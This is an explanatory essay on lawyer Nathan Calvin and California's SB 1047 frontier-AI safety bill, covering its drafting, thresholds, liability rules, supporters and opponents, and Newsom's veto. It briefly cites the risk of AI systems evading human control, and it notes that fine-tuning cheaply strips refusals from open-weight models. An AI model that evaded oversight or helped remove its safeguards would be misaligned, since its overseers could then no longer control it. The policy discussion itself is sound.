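# Nathan Calvin on SB 1047 and State Legislation as a Route to AI Safety Policy

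## Nathan Calvin, SB 1047 and how a California bill becomes law

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill meant to reduce the risk of catastrophe from the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. It would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to train to write and follow a safety plan. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

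Nathan Calvin is a lawyer who helped draft SB 1047 and campaigned for it. He has also worked on the state laws that followed, and he thinks people interested in AI policy underrate state legislatures as places to make it.

Calvin earned a law degree and a master's in public policy at Stanford. Encode's staff biography, *Nathan Calvin*, also lists a 2023 biosecurity fellowship at Johns Hopkins and a year as a technology policy fellow with the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee. He then became senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risk, where he worked on SB 1047. He is now general counsel and vice president of state affairs at Encode, another advocacy group. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, announcing a talk by Calvin in April 2026, described him as a central figure behind SB 53, the transparency law for frontier AI developers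 that California passed in 2025.

Most of what Calvin has said at length about SB 1047 comes from three interviews he gave before the veto. The first was in May 2024, for The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*. The other two were in August, for The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047* and the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. In all three, Calvin was an advocate trying to win a vote, and the hosts were friendly. Nathan Labenz of The Cognitive Revolution said in August that he would sign the bill if he were governor. Both of Labenz's programmes did include a serious critic, Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University. After the veto, the record consists mostly of press quotations, posts and shorter appearances. Calvin therefore made his fullest arguments before he knew the bill's outcome, so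 they are quite good evidence of what he expected but poor evidence of what he learned from it.

### The author and the sponsors

In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is called its author, whereas Congress calls that member the sponsor. A California sponsor is an outside organisation that helps to draft the bill and campaigns for it. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, listed three other senators (Roth, Rubio and Stern) as coauthors and three organisations as sponsors: the Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, and Encode Justice, which has since shortened its name to Encode. Calvin worked for one of these sponsors. Reference works can mix the two usages. The bill tracker FastDemocracy, in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), puts Senator Stern under the heading "Sponsors".

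The three organisations wanted the bill for somewhat different reasons. In *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2024 release from Wiener's office, Calvin spoke for the Action Fund about avoiding AI's most severe risks. Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode in 2020 while still at school, spoke of protecting her own and later generations. Teri Olle of Economic Security California complained that a few companies dominated the AI market, and welcomed the bill's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

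The Action Fund exists because of American tax law. Its parent, the Center for AI Safety, does technical research and has 501(c)(3) status, as charities and universities do. Gifts to a 501(c)(3) are tax-deductible, but it may do only a limited amount of lobbying. A 501(c)(4) such as the Action Fund may lobby without that limit, though its donors generally get no deduction. Calvin told The Cognitive Revolution that the Center created the Fund partly because policymakers, including Wiener, kept approaching it, and it wanted a vehicle for direct policy work that a 501(c)(3) could not do. A 501(c)(3) can in fact do some lobbying, but taking a bill from first draft to the governor's desk requires a great deal of it.

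Calvin says the sponsors gave technical advice and proposed language, while Wiener and his legislative director made the final decisions about the bill's text. He told 80,000 Hours that some bill authors defer heavily to their staff and outside helpers, but that Wiener was "very deeply in the details". A sponsor has an obvious motive for saying this, because a bill that looks like an advocacy group's own work is easier to attack. Still, the history of the text gives Calvin's account some support.

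### From intent bill to veto

Calvin traces SB 1047 to conversations about the dangers of AI at social gatherings in San Francisco. Wiener, who represents the city, took up the subject after hearing them. In September 2023 he introduced SB 294, an "intent bill". Such a bill comes too late in the year to move through the normal process, but it states what the legislature means to do and invites comment. In a release titled *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, his office promised to collect feedback through the autumn and return with a full text in January.

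SB 294 already proposed safety tests for the most advanced models, liability for foreseeable damage, and CalCompute. The release listed the Alignment Research Center, a research group founded by Paul Christiano, among those consulted, and mentioned none of the three later sponsors. Wiener then looked for organisations that could turn the outline into detailed legislation, and the sponsors put "technical meat on the bones", as Calvin described it. The sequence was not quite that simple, since Calvin also gives Wiener's early inquiries as one reason for creating the Action Fund. Still, Wiener had published the main ideas under his own name before the full bill existed. The sponsors mainly added the details, which in a law of this kind determine who has to do what.

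SB 1047 was introduced in the Senate on 7 February 2024. In California, committees must wait about a month before acting on a new bill. Meanwhile, the Rules Committee assigns it to policy committees, which consider it on its merits. Their staff, called consultants, write an analysis before each hearing; the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 1047 was 38 pages long. Consultants also negotiate amendments, and a sponsor does much of its work with them. Calvin told The Cognitive Revolution that when the bill was in the Assembly, Anthropic, a leading AI developer, sent a letter asking for changes. He said the senator's office, the sponsors and the committee staff went through the letter together and accepted a good fraction of the requests, some in altered form.

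A bill that would cost the state money must also pass an appropriations committee. The more expensive bills go onto its "suspense file", a list that the committee decides on in one sitting shortly before a deadline. Many bills go no further. SB 1047 went onto the list in each house and came off it both times, after ten days in May and eight in August. It came off in August only without the provision that would have created a new state regulator. Anthropic had objected to that regulator, but Calvin also attributed its removal to California's very large budget deficit, since the appropriations stage was the time to save costs.

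After the committees finish, the full house votes, and the other house then repeats the process. If the second house amends the bill, the first must vote again to accept the amendments, a step called concurrence. The governor then signs or vetoes the bill. In 2024 the legislature had until 31 August to finish and the governor had until 30 September to decide.

| Stage | Date in 2024 | Ayes–noes |
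|---|---|---|
| Senate Judiciary Committee | 2 April | 9–0 |
| Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 23 April | 11–0 |
| Senate Appropriations Committee | 16 May | 5–0 |
| Full Senate | 21 May | 32–1 |
| Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 18 June | 8–0 |
| Assembly Judiciary Committee | 2 July | 9–1 |
| Assembly Appropriations Committee | 15 August | 11–3 |
| Full Assembly | 28 August | 48–16 |
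| Senate concurrence | 29 August | 30–9 |
| Delivery to the governor | 9 September | – |
| Veto | 29 September | – |

These figures come from the legislative history that FastDemocracy reproduces. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) lists each member's vote and confirms the Assembly's 48–16, and Bustamante (2024), in *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*, gives the same totals for all three floor votes. Ghaffary (2024) reported the Assembly vote on the day as 41–9. Forty-one is the smallest possible majority in a chamber of eighty, so this was probably a partial count, taken before all the members had voted. Wiener's office announced 49–15 for the Assembly vote and then, in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, 29–9 for the concurrence vote. Members can change a vote after the count (the journal shows one doing so that same day, on a different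 bill), which may explain a discrepancy of one. None of these discrepancies affects the result. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that the bill had cleared "all six of the policy committees", but four were policy committees and two were appropriations committees.

No committee member voted against SB 1047 until July. In the Senate, the noes rose from one in May to nine in August, although the August text was weaker. Calvin had noticed that opposition outside the legislature also got louder, even though each round of amendments answered some objections. He was nonetheless "cautiously optimistic" about the Assembly, which did pass the bill, but he did not predict whether Newsom would sign it.

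California's legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, which means 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. SB 1047 had passed the Assembly with 48 votes, six short of that threshold. The last entry in the bill's history records that consideration of the veto is pending.

### Why Calvin wanted a law

Calvin described SB 1047 as picking up where President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had left off. The three dangers he took from the order were that AI might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons they could not have made before, that it might enable very severe cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and that AI systems might cause havoc by themselves while evading human control. In May 2024 he told The Cognitive Revolution that he was increasingly worried about malicious use, especially biological attack. He also called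 deepfakes, racial bias in government systems and the future of work important, but said the bill was not about them.

Calvin had two reasons for wanting legislation even though the executive order already covered these dangers. The order contained no liability and no protection for whistleblowers. It was also fragile, because a new administration could drop it or a court could find that the president had lacked the authority to issue it. President Trump did revoke the order in January 2025, on the first day of his new term.

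Calvin did not claim to know that any of the three dangers would materialise. "I am just very uncertain", he said in May, and in August he pointed out that some people had worried about GPT-4 before its release and that the model had turned out not to present those dangers. He argued that uncertainty is a reason to act early with light regulation. People insure a house without being sure that it will burn down, and a risk of a few per cent of something terrible is worth some expense. He added that liability costs a company nothing if its models do no harm. Luisa Rodriguez, interviewing him for 80,000 Hours, objected that testing costs money and that the prospect of liability changes behaviour whether or not the danger is real. Calvin fell back on the more modest claim that his case needs, which is that the costs were small compared with the cost of training such a model.

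The other half of the argument is that a government that waits until the danger is plain will act too late. A legislature takes a year to consider a bill, and perhaps several years if the first attempt fails, while the computing power used in training was growing at a more than exponential rate. Ball disagreed. He told The Cognitive Revolution that there had been no AI Chernobyl or Three Mile Island, and that if the country was going to smother a technology, as he thought it had done with nuclear power, it should at least have one concrete disaster to point to first.

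Calvin has used the same history for the opposite purpose. In *Why is the question no longer whether government regulates AI but how?*, a short podcast appearance from 2026, he warned that leaving AI unregulated would invite an accident of that kind, after which the public would tolerate hardly any risk. But Three Mile Island happened in a regulated industry. The federal government had been licensing civilian reactors since the 1950s, and Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1974, five years before the accident. The accident supports Calvin's fear of a backlash but not the idea that early regulation prevents one, and Ball can't use it as an example of regulators who waited for a disaster.

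Calvin described himself as an AI enthusiast, though some of his critics took him for an opponent of AI development. He said he used GPT-4 every day, disliked unnecessary bureaucracy, and admired Wiener's work on making housing easier to build. Saying this to technologists during the campaign was useful, but it also fits his support for SB 1047, which he called modest and contrasted with the licensing schemes and government testing that others in AI safety preferred.

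Calvin did not trust voluntary commitments. The large developers had made some on testing and security, at the White House and then at a summit in Seoul, and his simplest description of SB 1047 was that it wrote those commitments into law. He saw a collective action problem in which each company would like AI to be safe but also wants to release products quickly and make money, and "left to their own devices" companies will choose speed and profit. When executives ask for regulation, he said, they often mean that the government should impose their current practices on everyone else and let them certify themselves.

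This is in tension with something else Calvin told 80,000 Hours. To show that the bill would not hold companies back, he pointed to Anthropic, which said it could take safety seriously and stay at the leading edge, and which arguably had the best model in the world at the time. If safety and success are so compatible, competition should not threaten the commitments much. Calvin would have to reply that Anthropic showed what a company could do in the summer of 2024, and that neither Anthropic nor a rival had yet shown what it would do when a safety test was holding up a launch.

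## Drafting the bill: which models, which duties, whose liability

Wiener and the sponsors wrote SB 1047 for a company with a model ready to launch and a test result that weighed against launching it. The bill's rules on which companies it covered, what precautions they had to take and who was liable changed a good deal during 2024. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* and the California Legislature's April copy of the bill together show at least nine rounds of amendment between 20 March and 22 August.

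### Which models the bill covered

In the version that both houses passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required a "covered model" to have been trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or FLOP, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. That cost was calculated from average cloud prices when training began, not from what the developer actually paid.

The drafters took the 10^26 threshold from Biden's executive order. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that the largest models with publicly known figures had used about 10^25, so the threshold would apply to the next generation, which he expected in 2025. Nobody knew what those models would be able to do. Ball called this a "vibes based argument", because people could have said the same about GPT-4 when GPT-3 was the best model available. Calvin agreed that they could have, and thought that testing GPT-4 had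 been right.

In May the definition had no dollar figure, and a second branch covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Developers complained that they couldn't know in advance how well a model would perform. The larger problem was that training methods improve and computing gets cheaper, so the bill would have reached smaller and smaller companies. Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that it was disingenuous to say the bill applied only to big companies when everyone knew this would stop being true within five years. Calvin later credited online critics, including Charles Foster by name, with helping to improve the bill, citing its scope as one of the main examples. Wiener replaced the second branch with the $100 million floor. From 2027 a state agency could change the number of operations, but the dollar figure could change only with inflation.

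The drafters also had to decide who would be responsible for a model after someone else modified it, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on additional data). Under the May version of the bill, the original developer remained responsible for fine-tuned versions, however much work others had done on them. Labenz suggested a limit, which Calvin thought reasonable, and the final bill included one. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. Most summaries of the bill, including the one 80,000 Hours added to its interview, give only the $10 million threshold.

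To illustrate the difference, suppose computing costs $1 million per 10^24 operations, so 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million, and consider two hypothetical models, Alder and Birch.

| Model | Operations | Covered? | Who owes duties under SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, trained for $90 million | 9 × 10^25 | No | Nobody |
| Birch, trained for $150 million | 1.5 × 10^26 | Yes | Birch's developer |
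| A $12 million fine-tune of Birch | 1.2 × 10^25 | Not as a new model | Birch's developer |
| A $50,000 fine-tune of Birch | 5 × 10^22 | Not as a new model | Birch's developer, probably |

Even if computing were cheaper and Alder's $90 million bought 1.2 × 10^26 operations, Alder would still not be covered, because it would fail the dollar test. The $12 million fine-tune of Birch passes the dollar test but uses too few operations, so responsibility stays with Birch's developer. Responsibility would move to the fine-tuner only if the price of computing fell by 60 per cent, at which point $12 million would buy the necessary 3 × 10^25 operations. A $12 million fine-tune of Alder would fall outside the bill, because the original model must itself be covered.

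The "probably" in the last row is due to awkward drafting in the bill. Developers were responsible for "covered model derivatives", but the definition included copies fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes the $50,000 version. The drafters almost certainly didn't intend that, since removing a model's safeguards is cheap, and Calvin and Ball both assumed that the original developer would remain responsible. The bill would probably have covered Birch's developer anyway, because a separate clause required precautions against unsafe modification of the covered model itself.

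### What a developer had to do

Before training Birch, its developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol was a plan for testing whether the model, or a modified version of it, could cause critical harm: mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from certain causes, or something comparably serious. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the full one to the attorney general on request.

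Before releasing Birch, the developer had to carry out the assessment, record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. After release, it had 72 hours to report any safety incident, such as a theft of the model that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

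Shutdown meant stopping training and every copy of the model under the developer's control. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, had written a letter against the bill, and Calvin said the letter was wrong to treat this duty as covering open-source models. The final text supports Calvin, since copies that others have downloaded are outside the developer's control.

The spring version exempted developers from most of these duties if they certified, before training or after testing, that their model was not capable of such harm. A false certification risked a perjury charge, and opponents said the bill would send start-up founders to prison. Calvin replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie and that start-ups weren't covered. Wiener removed the perjury provision anyway. The final text also dropped the exemption and instead required a senior executive to sign an annual statement of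 compliance.

Audit requirements, by contrast, became stricter. In May the bill barely mentioned outside checks, and Labenz wanted compulsory testing by independent experts. Calvin liked the idea but feared that companies would hire a firm like Deloitte to go through a checklist and then assume they had done enough. The final bill required a third-party audit every year from 2026, with a redacted report for the public. The auditor would check whether the developer had followed the law and its own protocol. This was less than Labenz wanted, because an auditor could do it without testing the model.

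The whistleblower clause protected employees who gave the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner evidence of a violation or of an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Employees included contractors and unpaid advisers who assessed such risks. The protection applied even if the dangerous model was too small for the bill to cover, as long as the company also had a covered model. Labenz had a personal interest in the clause because he had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI removed him from the programme after he discussed what he was seeing with people in AI safety. SB 1047 would not have helped him, because he had gone to colleagues rather than the state and had concluded that the model was safe to release.

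The bill gave cloud companies duties too. They had to identify customers who were buying enough computing to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off. Earlier versions also required cloud companies to set transparent, non-discriminatory prices, though these pricing rules had little to do with catastrophe. Calvin listed their removal among the changes that came out of the committees and the talks with Anthropic, but he didn't say who had objected to them.

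Calvin put the cost of complying at "single-digit percents of the cost of training the model". That would be $1.5 million to $13.5 million for Birch, and $1 million to $9 million for a model just over the $100 million threshold. He had asked people who knew what such testing and security involve, but he gave no breakdown, and the top of the range is nine times the bottom. The estimate is precise enough to support his reply to the start-ups that anyone who can spend $100 million on training can afford safety tests, but it leaves out the cost of a delayed launch or a lawsuit.

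### Reasonable care

Earlier drafts required a developer to give "reasonable assurance" that its model would not pose a risk of critical harm. The final bill required "reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risks, a change Calvin called subtle but important. Under the new wording, a developer would answer for its own conduct rather than vouch for its model. Reasonable care is also the ordinary standard of negligence law, so courts have long applied it, but not to frontier AI.

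Some of the bill's critics confused reasonable care with strict liability. Suppose someone uses Birch to attack an electricity grid and does $600 million of damage. Under strict liability, the developer pays because its product caused the damage, however careful it was. Under reasonable care, the developer pays only if it failed to take precautions that a sensible company would have taken. The bill listed factors for a court to weigh, including the quality of the protocol, whether the company had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of other companies developing similarly powerful models. That comparison suits Calvin's hope for a "race to the top", but it would also make a careless company look normal if its rivals were careless too.

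The ban on release fits this account less well, because it applied whenever an unreasonable risk existed and didn't mention care. A developer that had tested diligently and missed something could argue that the risk was reasonable given what it knew, but a court might not agree.

Only the attorney general could sue for penalties, and only where a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The penalties ran to 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. For Birch, that is $15 million and then $45 million. The first figure is barely more than the top of Calvin's range for compliance costs, so the penalty alone would have done little to deter a large company. The attorney general could also seek damages, which in the grid case might be forty times as much.

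Calvin presented all this as largely a reminder that everyone already has a duty to take reasonable care. A disclaimer in a software licence, he said, binds the user who accepts it but not a stranger whom the software harms. Ball answered in August, on The Cognitive Revolution, that courts have generally made it very hard to sue software developers for negligence. They might have treated AI the same way, and SB 1047 would have settled the matter against the developers. I think Ball has the better of this exchange on Calvin's own account, because Calvin also wanted the duty in a statute so that nobody would have to persuade companies of it from old court cases.

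Ball's practical fear was that an ambitious prosecutor might act on incomplete evidence. Investigators might learn that a hacker had used a certain model without knowing what it had contributed, and one judge would then decide for the whole country what "materially enabled" means. Calvin replied that the common law already works like this. Ball also thought the $500 million damage threshold was lower than it sounds. The definition of critical infrastructure was broad enough to include hospitals and banks, and he guessed that knocking out one wastewater plant's computers for a couple of days might do that much damage.

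### Ball's regulator

Under the early drafts, developers would have submitted their certifications to a new Frontier Model Division. Calvin said this did not make the division a central regulator, because it could not license models or approve training runs. Committee staff described a broader role in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), which refers to a state entity "to oversee the development of these models".

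Ball objected to the division's funding as well as its duties. It would depend on fees and fines from AI companies, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission depends on fees from the nuclear industry, so legislators could not easily shrink it if the danger faded. He also expected doctors, lawyers, teachers and others protecting their jobs to use any such body against AI. Anthropic worried instead that California would struggle to find the money and technical staff.

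When Wiener dropped the division, some of its work went to the Government Operations Agency, which Ball described as the state's back office for personnel and computing. The agency would adjust the compute threshold, write binding rules for auditors and issue guidance to developers. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have to approve all of this. Labenz told his listeners that the board had been removed, but it is in the final text.

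Ball said the changes had made him considerably less worried. He still distrusted the guidance as "soft law", meaning advice that companies dare not ignore. The bill's text gives him some support, since developers had to "consider" the guidance, and a court judging their care would surely ask whether they had. He could also imagine the opposite failure, in which officials write 36-page memos about managing risk, companies tick the boxes, and everyone stops paying attention.

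Ball had a more fundamental objection to the vague standards. Calvin had said that the bill made companies keep doing "this", meaning the testing they already did. Ball replied that the bill never specified "this" and just told companies to work out what safety requires and be sued if they got it wrong. He wanted scientists to develop standards before legislators wrote laws around them. Calvin said he would love to have five years for that but didn't think it safe to count on them. He admitted that the vagueness of reasonable care was "both a bug and a feature". The flexibility had some value, because a law that specified the right tests in 2024 would have needed rewriting very soon, but Ball was right that developers would have to find out in court what reasonable care meant.

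### Open weights

Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. The bill did not treat such models as a separate category, but Calvin conceded that their developers might find it harder to comply, because reasonable care extended to what other people might do with a modified copy.

Meta, which released its Llama models this way, had the most at stake. Calvin imagined a future Llama that Meta's own tests show to be good at attacking critical infrastructure. Meta trains it to refuse such requests and releases it, then someone removes the refusals for a very small sum and causes a catastrophe. Calvin thought Meta could not then disclaim all responsibility, because the modification was so foreseeable. Labenz cited research by FAR AI, a safety research group, in which even innocent fine-tuning removed a model's refusals.

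Ball pointed out that hardly any fine-tuning project costs $10 million, so Meta would be responsible for nearly every version of a covered Llama, in uses it could not list in advance. In May, before the bill had a dollar floor, he had predicted the "gradual death of open source AI" as more models crossed the threshold. Start-ups complained that the bill, though it would not bind them, might stop Meta from releasing the models they built on. Calvin took this objection more seriously than the claim that start-ups would themselves have to comply.

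Calvin answered that the bill would block a release only if the model cost more than $100 million to train, tests showed that it could cause a catastrophe, and the developer had found no way to release it safely. Open models below that cost, he said, would keep improving every year. He and Ball both had hopes for tamper-resistant training, which makes safeguards hard to remove. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, was working on it. If it succeeded, it would be clear what reasonable care required of Meta, but Ball noted that the training seemed to make models slightly worse.

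No amendment could have satisfied Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and educator whom Calvin named when asked for a critic he respected. As Calvin described Howard's view, releasing weights amounts to publishing a long list of numbers, and government should never be able to stop anyone from doing that. Howard did not deny that AI might be dangerous, but he thought wide access was the best way to understand and improve it. Calvin, who had once spent a summer at the American Civil Liberties Union, saw the appeal of such a rule but would not apply it to numbers that could shut down an electricity grid. He compared the argument to saying that plutonium is just a combination of molecules. The comparison is a bit loose, since plutonium is not a form of expression and can't be copied for free. But an absolute rule would also protect the release of weights that could shut down a grid, and Calvin's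 position is much easier to defend in that case.

### Did the threshold hold up?

Calvin accepted that the bill would miss some dangerous models, a complaint Newsom later repeated in his veto. He defended the bill's threshold partly by comparing it to a speed limit, which is arbitrary but clear. His better argument was that if someone can build a dangerous model for $10,000, no state law will stop it from spreading, so the law should aim at projects large enough for a state to influence. He was counting on dangerous models being expensive and on training efficiency improving by "a single-digit multiple" each year. If efficiency jumped by a factor of 10,000, he said, the bill would not do much.

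Calvin was right about the yearly rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability and estimates that training methods were improving about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model as good as one that cost $100 million would cost about $2.8 million two years later, even if computing got no cheaper. After a little over five years, the gain would reach 10,000-fold. So even if the bill worked at first, it would quite soon face the conditions in which Calvin thought it wouldn't work.

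A fixed line can survive this if the most capable models keep growing enough to stay above it. Anthropic's mostly did not. In a note reproduced by Willison (2025), a writer said Anthropic had told them that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the total includes the reinforcement learning that follows the first stage of training. A reply there noted that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

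SB 1047 would therefore have missed most of a leading developer's new models in 2026, regardless of their cost. Starting in 2027, the state agency could have lowered the threshold for training operations to cover models that were expensive but efficiently trained, but it could not have changed the $100 million floor. A model like Sonnet 3.7 would still have been exempt unless cloud prices were several times what Anthropic had paid. The amendment that protected start-ups thus also removed the easiest way to keep the law up to date.

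Ball had said in May 2024 that he knew of no better threshold, and he saw the difficulty of finding one as a reason not to regulate models at all. Kaplan discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It tracks capability more closely than a count of operations does, but it doesn't reflect what the model later learns through reinforcement learning.

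## The coalition, the veto and the second attempt

The sponsors' coalition got SB 1047 through the legislature, but Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which Wiener and some of the same advocates had built largely from the parts of SB 1047 that Newsom's advisers could accept.

### Supporters and opponents

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio lent SB 1047 scientific authority. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun of Meta, who opposed the bill and dismissed many of the risks behind it as science fiction. Hinton called for "legislation with real teeth" in a statement that Wiener's office included in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. Because the three disagreed, legislators could not settle the matter by deferring to the experts, but they could hardly dismiss the risks as fantasy.

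Unions had a different kind of influence, since Democrats control California's legislature. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that the sponsors had not known in advance that SEIU, a very large service workers' union, would support them. The sponsors' joint release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), also listed as supporters the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the state labour federation, more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies and the start-ups Imbue, Notion and Magic. The start-ups' support was useful because opponents kept saying that the bill would ruin companies like them. Support from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, helped in a similar way in the argument over open-weight models, which he champions. KQED reported that Elon Musk also supported the bill, though he called it "a tough call".

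The sponsors also said that 77 per cent of California voters supported the bill, but their release identified neither the pollster nor who paid for the poll. In *Sen. Scott Wiener on California Senate Bill 53*, by Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener (2025), a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, Wiener said a poll run jointly by supporters and opponents had also found support close to 80 per cent. Kevin Frazier, one of the hosts, compared such polls to asking people whether quasars will end the world, which nobody knows but which sounds scary. Few voters can have had a settled view of such a technical bill, so the polls are better evidence that it was not unpopular than that voters would punish Newsom for vetoing it.

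Calvin thought the loudest opponent was Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies. In a letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that the bill would catch start-ups, many of which had raised over $100 million to train models. But a start-up could raise that much without spending it all on computing for one model. The firm also counted three existing models above the bill's threshold for fine-tuning, but developers had trained all three from scratch rather than fine-tuning them. The firm was more persuasive about the perjury provision still in the bill. Executives would have to swear to the size of risks that nobody could measure, and their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates useless.

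The larger companies objected more quietly. Google and Meta sent Wiener letters of concern, and Meta warned that the bill would make California a worse place to develop AI, as ThePrint reported. OpenAI supported the aim of safe development but said that rules affecting national security and competitiveness should be federal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature in its letter to Newsom (2024).

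Calvin suspected that many opponents cared less about this bill than about what might follow it. He thought they feared that other states would copy California, or that SB 1047 was the first step towards shutting down AI development, and so wanted to "slam the door shut" on regulating models at all. This would explain why opposition grew as the bill got weaker. But people can also object to regulating models on principle, and amending the details won't satisfy them. After the August amendments, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) thanked the Assembly for the improvements but still found substantial problems with the bill's "underlying construct".

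The most prominent Democrat against the bill was Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, who represents San Francisco in Congress. She called it "well-intentioned but ill informed" and "more harmful than helpful" (Silicon Republic, *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill*, 2024). Politico reported that Wiener might one day run against Pelosi's daughter for Pelosi's seat, but Pelosi told KQED that her opposition had nothing to do with elections. In *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*, by Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2024), Dean Ball said that federal politicians rarely comment on state bills, and that he didn't know of any who had supported SB 1047. Pelosi's opposition probably mattered more than a venture capitalist's to a Democratic governor considering a veto.

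### Anthropic's two letters

On 23 July Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee under the heading "support if amended". It objected mainly that the state could sue a company over an inadequate safety plan before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic doubted that anyone yet knew enough to judge such plans. Its own plan was the first in the industry, and the first product launch under it had exposed many ambiguities.

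Anthropic proposed that each company should design and publish its own plan, and that the state should normally step in before a catastrophe only if a company had no plan, broke its plan or lied about it. If a defect in the plan contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability, even if somebody else had misused the model. Anthropic wrote that courts don't blame a laptop manufacturer for what a terrorist does with its laptop, but that an AI developer can train its model to refuse to help.

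Calvin told 80,000 Hours that people had misread this letter as opposition when Anthropic was "currently neutral". Ball called "support if amended" California's polite way of saying "oppose". Anthropic wrote that it "does not support SB 1047 in its current form" and promised support only if the legislature made every change the company had asked for. Calvin was right about the formal position, but a letter that lists a bill's "substantial drawbacks" also helps the bill's opponents.

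The legislature made some of the changes. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own proposal. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that "we are not certain of this". He still disliked the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm, and the state's power to write binding rules for auditors. In their release, the sponsors summarised all this by saying that Anthropic believed the bill was "good on balance".

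Amodei also blamed the bill's proponents for some of the opposition, writing that they had underrated the importance of avoiding needless burdens "until very late in the process". Ball agreed, though he thought much of the criticism of Wiener was unfair. He said critics had repeated the same fundamental objections for months while the core of the bill did not change. Wiener remembers it differently. He says he texted his 2023 outline to investors and technologists who he knew might hate it, and "you could hear a pin drop". He then showed a draft to several future opponents, some of whom called it reasonable. Both accounts can be true, since people who ignored the early outline may still have had good objections months later.

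Frazier drew the opposite lesson from the bargaining. He thought Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had too much influence over the bill, and that if the test of a law is whether the labs like it, the labs will always find a reason to oppose it.

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom (2024) objected that SB 1047's threshold limited it to the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a model was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted any law to be based on evidence about where AI was heading.

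Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who had himself criticised the bill, found Newsom's veto message "extremely puzzling". Newsom praised innovation and then faulted the bill for covering too few models. These objections are consistent if he wanted to regulate uses of AI, whatever the size of the model. That approach works for software that screens job applicants but works badly for the dangers SB 1047 was about, because a person who wants help with a biological weapon can ask a general-purpose chatbot. Ball also disliked the idea, and imagined separate AI rules for dentists and plumbers. He did think Newsom had a point about model size. OpenAI had just released o1, which did better on benchmarks by computing for longer before it answered, and which apparently fell below the bill's threshold.

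Newsom agreed with the sponsors that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe and that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. Wiener replied that the governor was complaining the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". Calvin called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble", and Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the technology industry's power. None of them answered the point about small models, although Calvin had given a decent reply in August.

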